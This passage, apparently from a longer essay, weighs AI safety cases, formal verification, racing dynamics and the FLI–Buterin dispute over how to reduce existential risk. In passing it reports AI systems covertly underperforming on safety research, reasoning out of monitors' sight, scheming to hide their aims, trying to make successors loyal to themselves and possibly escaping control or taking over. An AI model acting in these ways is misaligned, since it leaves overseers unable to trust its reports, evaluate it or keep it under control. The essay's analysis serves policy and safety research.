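Andrew Dickson, a critic of this approach, objects that a proof covers the model of the world and not the world itself, and that nobody has specified "harm" formally. If the verifier proves that the chance of breaking the specification is at most *ε*, the total risk can still be as high as

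*ε* + P(the world behaves in a way the model excludes) + P(a harm occurs that the specification leaves out).

A better proof reduces only *ε*. The other two terms could easily be thousands of times larger, as with any calculated risk that depends on a possibly flawed argument. They are fairly small for the dam, because engineers understand water and can measure its level. But for an AI that gives scientific advice to millions of people, the world model would have to cover what those people might do with the advice, and no formula yet captures everything that would count as an existential catastrophe.

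Proponents reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. The detail it needs depends on the task and the specification, so developers can begin with bounded tasks and use conservative models where they are unsure. This is a good answer for dams and perhaps for power grids or laboratory machines. It is much weaker for open-ended work, because a model that allows for every possible human reaction would make almost any action impossible to prove safe. The guarantee also applies only to systems that stay within their bounded tasks, while much of the concern about existential risk involves systems that can do almost anything.

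The work is still at an early stage in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, which would use learned world models that people can check formally. Researchers can already train world models and measure how much error the models' simplifications introduce. They also have methods that guarantee a learning system's new behaviour is a safe improvement on the old. But a world model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) points out that errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

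Today's leading models pose a further problem because nobody designed them to be verified. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* raises a similar doubt about language models and adds that strong assurances, even if possible, might come too late. AI's rapid progress in mathematics should help with the verifier, but it does much less for the other two components because deciding what counts as harm isn't a mathematical problem.

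### Current practice

Developers' own safety cases are far less ambitious. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

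卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety argument must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

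These rules are a sensible guard against a team persuading itself that its own model is safe, but they depend on employees feeling free to object. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right, a dissent report will be worth much less.

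The evidence for these arguments is also getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of reasoning is not reliable evidence of safety. This weakens arguments from visible reasoning, which were among the three that Clymer and colleagues rated highest overall in 2024. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. A poor test score is therefore not reliable evidence of safety either, which weakens inability arguments because they assume that testers have seen the best a model can do.

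### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the form of the safety case without the engineering practices that make it useful. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, record who accepted the remaining risk, and continue until the system goes out of use. AI researchers usually start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

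They also find mistakes in the arguments themselves. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. Safety engineers call the result of such habits "paper safety", a document that mainly confirms a decision somebody has already made. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* also raises the concern that asking researchers to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. It quotes Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking.

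OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this criticism because they apply during training. But an aircraft engineer chooses each part and knows roughly why it works, while AI developers train a network and then have to find out what they have made. A careful record of their decisions would help, but it wouldn't give them the understanding that engineers in other industries already have.

Long (2026), a doctoral student among the York safety engineers, goes further in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubting that anyone yet knows how to apply their methods to advanced AI. Engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, which separates what they are responsible for from the environment. They miss risks they should have dealt with if the boundary is too tight, and a boundary that is too wide makes them responsible for things they can't control. They also specify the operating conditions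 under which the system has to be safe, such as motorways in dry weather for a self-driving car.

Neither is easy to define for a highly capable agent. Such an agent might write new software, start copies of itself on other computers or persuade people to act for it, and it is unclear which of these belong inside the boundary. It could also change its operating conditions by its own actions, which a car on a dry motorway cannot do. Long thinks researchers in agent foundations already study these questions. Developers can avoid some of them by confining the agent, as Buhl and colleagues do with their offline data centre, but not once a company connects the agent to the internet and lets customers decide what it does.

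## Can technical research do it alone?

Even if researchers found a way to make any powerful AI system reliably safe, existential risk from AI would become extremely low only if three more conditions held. Every developer of dangerous systems would have to use the method. It would have to be impossible for anyone to steal the systems and strip out their safeguards, or to use them to cause a catastrophe. And people would have to keep control of their own future even with many safe systems acting together.

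### From one safe system to a safe world

An extremely low target leaves almost no room for unsafe systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that the existential risk from AI is 10% and that every dangerous system contributes equally to it. If developers used a perfect safety method on 99% of those systems, the other 1% would pose a risk of one in 1,000. To reduce the risk to one in a million, developers would have to use the method on 99.999%. Safe systems might help contain unsafe ones, which would relax this requirement, but someone would have to show that the defence works.

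Competition gives developers a reason to hold back on safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates the engineering work of AI development to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If all three instead face a common limit on the share that goes to capability research, the race takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one company restrains itself, the risk falls much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

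Gan's percentages are not forecasts, because the main inputs come from an illustrative scenario in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The comparison also depends on the assumption that five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A scientific breakthrough could speed up that growth much more. The common limit works largely because it gives safety researchers almost four times as long, so the model is not evidence that their research is unimportant.

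Companies have not yet agreed to a common limit. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race.

Theft can undo a careful developer's work. A thief who copies a model's weights can retrain it without the safeguards, and a thief who learns the training methods can build another model. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) points out that this can happen even if the developer never releases a dangerous model, and that current security is too weak to keep states out. Even without theft, a system that faithfully does what its user wants could help someone make a biological weapon, and better obedience would only make it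 more useful for that.

AI systems that are each safe and secure might still be dangerous together. In a Future of Life Institute podcast (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch discussed the view that existential risk is most likely to arise through externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. For example, a factory and its customers may both be satisfied while its smoke makes the neighbours ill. Similarly, thousands of AI systems could each serve their owners well while their combined effects endangered everyone.

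The podcast also covered research that commercial incentives may leave undone. In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked what principles could direct technical research towards humanity's long-term survival. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) assessed existing fields by how much they might help. If externalities are the main danger, research that makes a company's product follow its customers' instructions may do little for humanity as a whole, and the company would probably pay for it anyway.

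Since 2025 researchers have discussed a slower form of this danger, called gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, companies replace workers with cheaper AI, governments come to depend on taxes from automated businesses, and people leave more and more decisions to AI advisers. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service, so citizens could lose influence as that need disappears, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. If the loss became permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe. Voters might foresee this and prevent it, and well-behaved AI advisers could warn them. But a company or country that refused to automate might lose out to others that did, so prevention would again need common rules.

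These limits don't undermine FLI's goal, because the call asks researchers only to assist humanity. Technical research can help with all three conditions: cheap safety methods are easier for rivals to adopt, better computer security protects model weights, and some researchers already study how groups of AI agents behave. But technical research can't make a reluctant company use its results.

### Time and commercial pressure

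Researchers may also run out of time. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, lists safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint on capabilities as the three factors in developing advanced AI safely. Safety progress takes time, and a developer who doesn't have enough time at some stage has to slow down.

A government could enforce this by requiring a safety case. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and would halt development until it had answered their concerns. Westover argues against relying on such a rule now:

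1. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
2. Safety cases will therefore rest on unprincipled judgements, and people will find them confusing and controversial.
3. Companies will face strong pressure to continue AI progress.
4. So auditors will probably let dangerous models through, and companies will carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

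The first premise is close to what supporters of safety cases admit. Buhl and colleagues, who sketched the safety case based on debate, say that nobody could make a strong one with current techniques. The words "even in theory" go slightly too far, because their sketch describes what a good case would look like if researchers could establish its unproved assumptions.

The last step is more doubtful. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so if no compelling case exists, a strict auditor would reject every dangerous model and the rule would amount to a ban. Westover lists an overly long pause among the rule's lesser risks. His main prediction holds only if auditors yield to pressure to approve models. That seems quite likely, because without an agreed standard of proof, an auditor can't easily show what a company has failed to prove, while everyone can see the lost revenue and the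 rival catching up.

Westover also argues that perfect auditors would not be enough. Even if a test could always show whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, a rule based on it would not cover the theft of models and methods that the company kept to itself. The rule would also stop development only at the last moment, which he compares to braking at the edge of a cliff. He would rather restrict AI research immediately, for example by letting companies do it only with models at least six months old, and then seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

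Others had argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrived within about four years. A company would need security that could resist the most capable states, which is very hard to build so quickly without crippling productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them, and it would be hard to get the evidence for this with known methods. On this view, companies had less than a 20% chance of succeeding before they deployed such AI, and were unlikely to pause unless outsiders forced them to. Since then, frontier models have begun to solve more problems without visible reasoning, which makes scheming even harder to rule out.

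Supporters of safety cases reply that a duty to show low risk is useful before anyone can fully meet it. It gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, and a company whose rivals have the same duty loses less by being careful. The AI Futures Project, on whose blog Westover's essay appeared, makes this case best. It argues that a limit on risk rewards whatever lowers the risk, while a limit on computing power slows safe and dangerous work alike. To stay under a risk limit, a company might choose a safer but less efficient training method, monitor its internal models more closely, or withdraw a model that it caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Under the project's proposal, several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would enforce a maximum.

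The group calls this its best guess at the ideal regime but accepts that the regime needs competent assessors and that companies will pressure them. A bad version could also displace rules that are harder to game. The group therefore suggests starting with simpler limits on computing power or on the use of new models in AI research, so it disagrees with Westover more about what to aim for than about what to do now. Less rigorous safety cases might be easier to produce, but Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects them to have relatively small effects, especially on less responsible companies.

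Technical research is still useful. If researchers learned how to make a compelling case, Westover's first premise would no longer be true, and a law requiring such a case would be far easier to enforce.

### How much risk could research remove?

The AI Futures Project illustrates what a safety-case regime might achieve, using hypothetical numbers rather than estimates of the real risk. In its example, AI developed at full speed goes from fully automating coding to outperforming the best experts in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime lowers this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the remaining risk averages roughly 1% per company per month.

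If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk is about 40% over 17 months and about 60% over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore allows a high total risk unless the dangerous period is short. The group calls the 1% limit "enormously high" compared with the standard for aircraft.

A risk of 40% is 400,000 times a target of one in a million. The difference is easier to grasp in terms of cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is then

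*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39, and 40% to about 0.51, so the regime cuts the hazard by a factor of 2.7, or about 1.4 halvings. Reducing the probability from 75% to one in a million would take about 20 halvings of the hazard.

Nobody knows how much research that would require, because, as Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan instead fits a value to the AI Futures scenario. With that value, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so 20 halvings would take nearly five years. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The five-year figure is only as reliable as the invented numbers behind it. It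 holds only if the twentieth halving is as easy as the first, and it leaves out the danger from models already in use during the wait.

Even a much weaker goal could fail for the same reason. Gan considers a government that promises to keep the risk near 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The final model's hazard would have to be halved about 5.8 times, which would take 17.2 months of nothing but safety research at the fitted productivity. Development can last at most 30 months, so if the true productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

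The fellowships face this uncertainty on a smaller scale. A reviewer can check whether a technique detects deception in test models, but can't tell whether it would halve existential risk or reduce it by a thousandth. Researchers can't determine the effect by counting existential catastrophes, so they would have to link something they can measure, such as how often a model evades its monitors, to the chance of losing control of AI.

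### FLI's campaign and Buterin's break with it

If safety research needs more time and common rules, an organisation that wants the risk to be very low has good reason to campaign for both. FLI moved in that direction in October 2025, when it organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

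Buterin, whose gift paid for much of FLI's growth, publicly distanced himself from this strategy in March 2026. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes his post on X. He recalled that in 2021 FLI had shown him a roadmap covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work for peace and better public knowledge. He had expected FLI to raise $10–25 million by selling the cryptocurrency he gave it, but it raised about $500 million. He feared that political campaigning with so much money could produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile".

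His example was biosafety, where he said FLI mainly wanted AI models and machines that synthesise biological material to refuse dangerous requests. Users can get around such restrictions in many ways, and he thought relying on them could lead first to a ban on open-source AI and then to support for one "good" company's global dominance.

Buterin prefers to build defences. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, because some technologies can reduce the harm that others do. He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He does not rely on defences alone, and in January 2025 he also called for liability and regulatory safeguards, as Bitcoinist reported.

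Defensive technology would make the first of the three conditions less strict. If vaccines, secure software and other protections are good enough, humanity can survive even if some developers ignore safety. But *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply to Buterin on the forum LessWrong, objects that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any they can foresee. Defenders may also need help from AI systems they can't trust. Buterin's approach therefore looks weaker against the systems that worry FLI most than against human misuse and moderately capable AI.

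Buterin (2026) returned to the question on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, who opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, employees who believe that their AI company is recklessly building potentially world-ending technology should quit and tell governments and the media why. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment would get as far ahead as they can, pause when AI is about to become really dangerous, and work on making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

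Buterin objects that almost everyone in a conflict believes they are on the right side, so a plan in which the good side must win gives every other group a reason to race too. He claims only medium confidence in this. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would rather distribute defensive AI tools widely and split a powerful model's weights between several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation controls them.

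Buterin also sympathises with companies that publish their models' weights. Gan's model of the race partly supports this view. In it, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real releases come late and leave much out, and anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. So openness may weaken the race while making misuse harder to prevent.

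The case for FLI's campaign is that defences and alignment research both need time, and companies racing each other won't provide it. The prohibition would also cover the systems that are hardest to defend against. Technical research would help determine when the prohibition ended, because the call makes its end depend partly on scientific agreement about safety. Buterin still has reason to worry, because a ban needs a powerful enforcer, and people would then depend on that enforcer's restraint. But the two sides agree on a good deal. Buterin praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports and which warns against concentrated power. FLI's employment pledge also discourages fellows from joining the kind of company that SURA urges people to leave.

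### Is the target too strict?

Some AI safety researchers think the field spends too much effort on expensive, high-assurance methods that companies would adopt only under strong political pressure, and too little on cheap precautions that a company in a hurry might accept. Simple arithmetic supports this view. Lowering a risk from 10% to 5% removes five percentage points, while lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million removes about a tenth of a point, so the first reduction prevents about fifty times as much expected harm.

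A strict target could also do harm if governments made meeting it a condition for developing AI at all. The think tank IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It proposes that governments act only if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. A student who spends five years on systems that don't exist yet also gives up five years of work on faulty software that hurts people today. In that work, researchers can identify the victims and check whether they have helped.

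The best reply is that the fellowships' goal guides a small research programme and does not decide what anyone may build. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that their customers notice. They have much less reason to spend years on a failure that might happen only once, so a charity can add more by funding that work. Simple precautions can also stop working as models improve. A monitor that detects bad behaviour in today's models may miss it in a later model that has learned to hide its plans, and researchers who had worked only on such monitors would have no better method ready.

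This reply justifies a specialised fellowship, but not moving the whole field to long-term work. It also does nothing for people whom AI harms now, so other funders would have to look after their interests. If very capable systems arrive before any high-assurance method is ready, as people who expect short timelines predict, easy precautions will be the only ones available, and they probably deserve the larger share of effort over the next few years.
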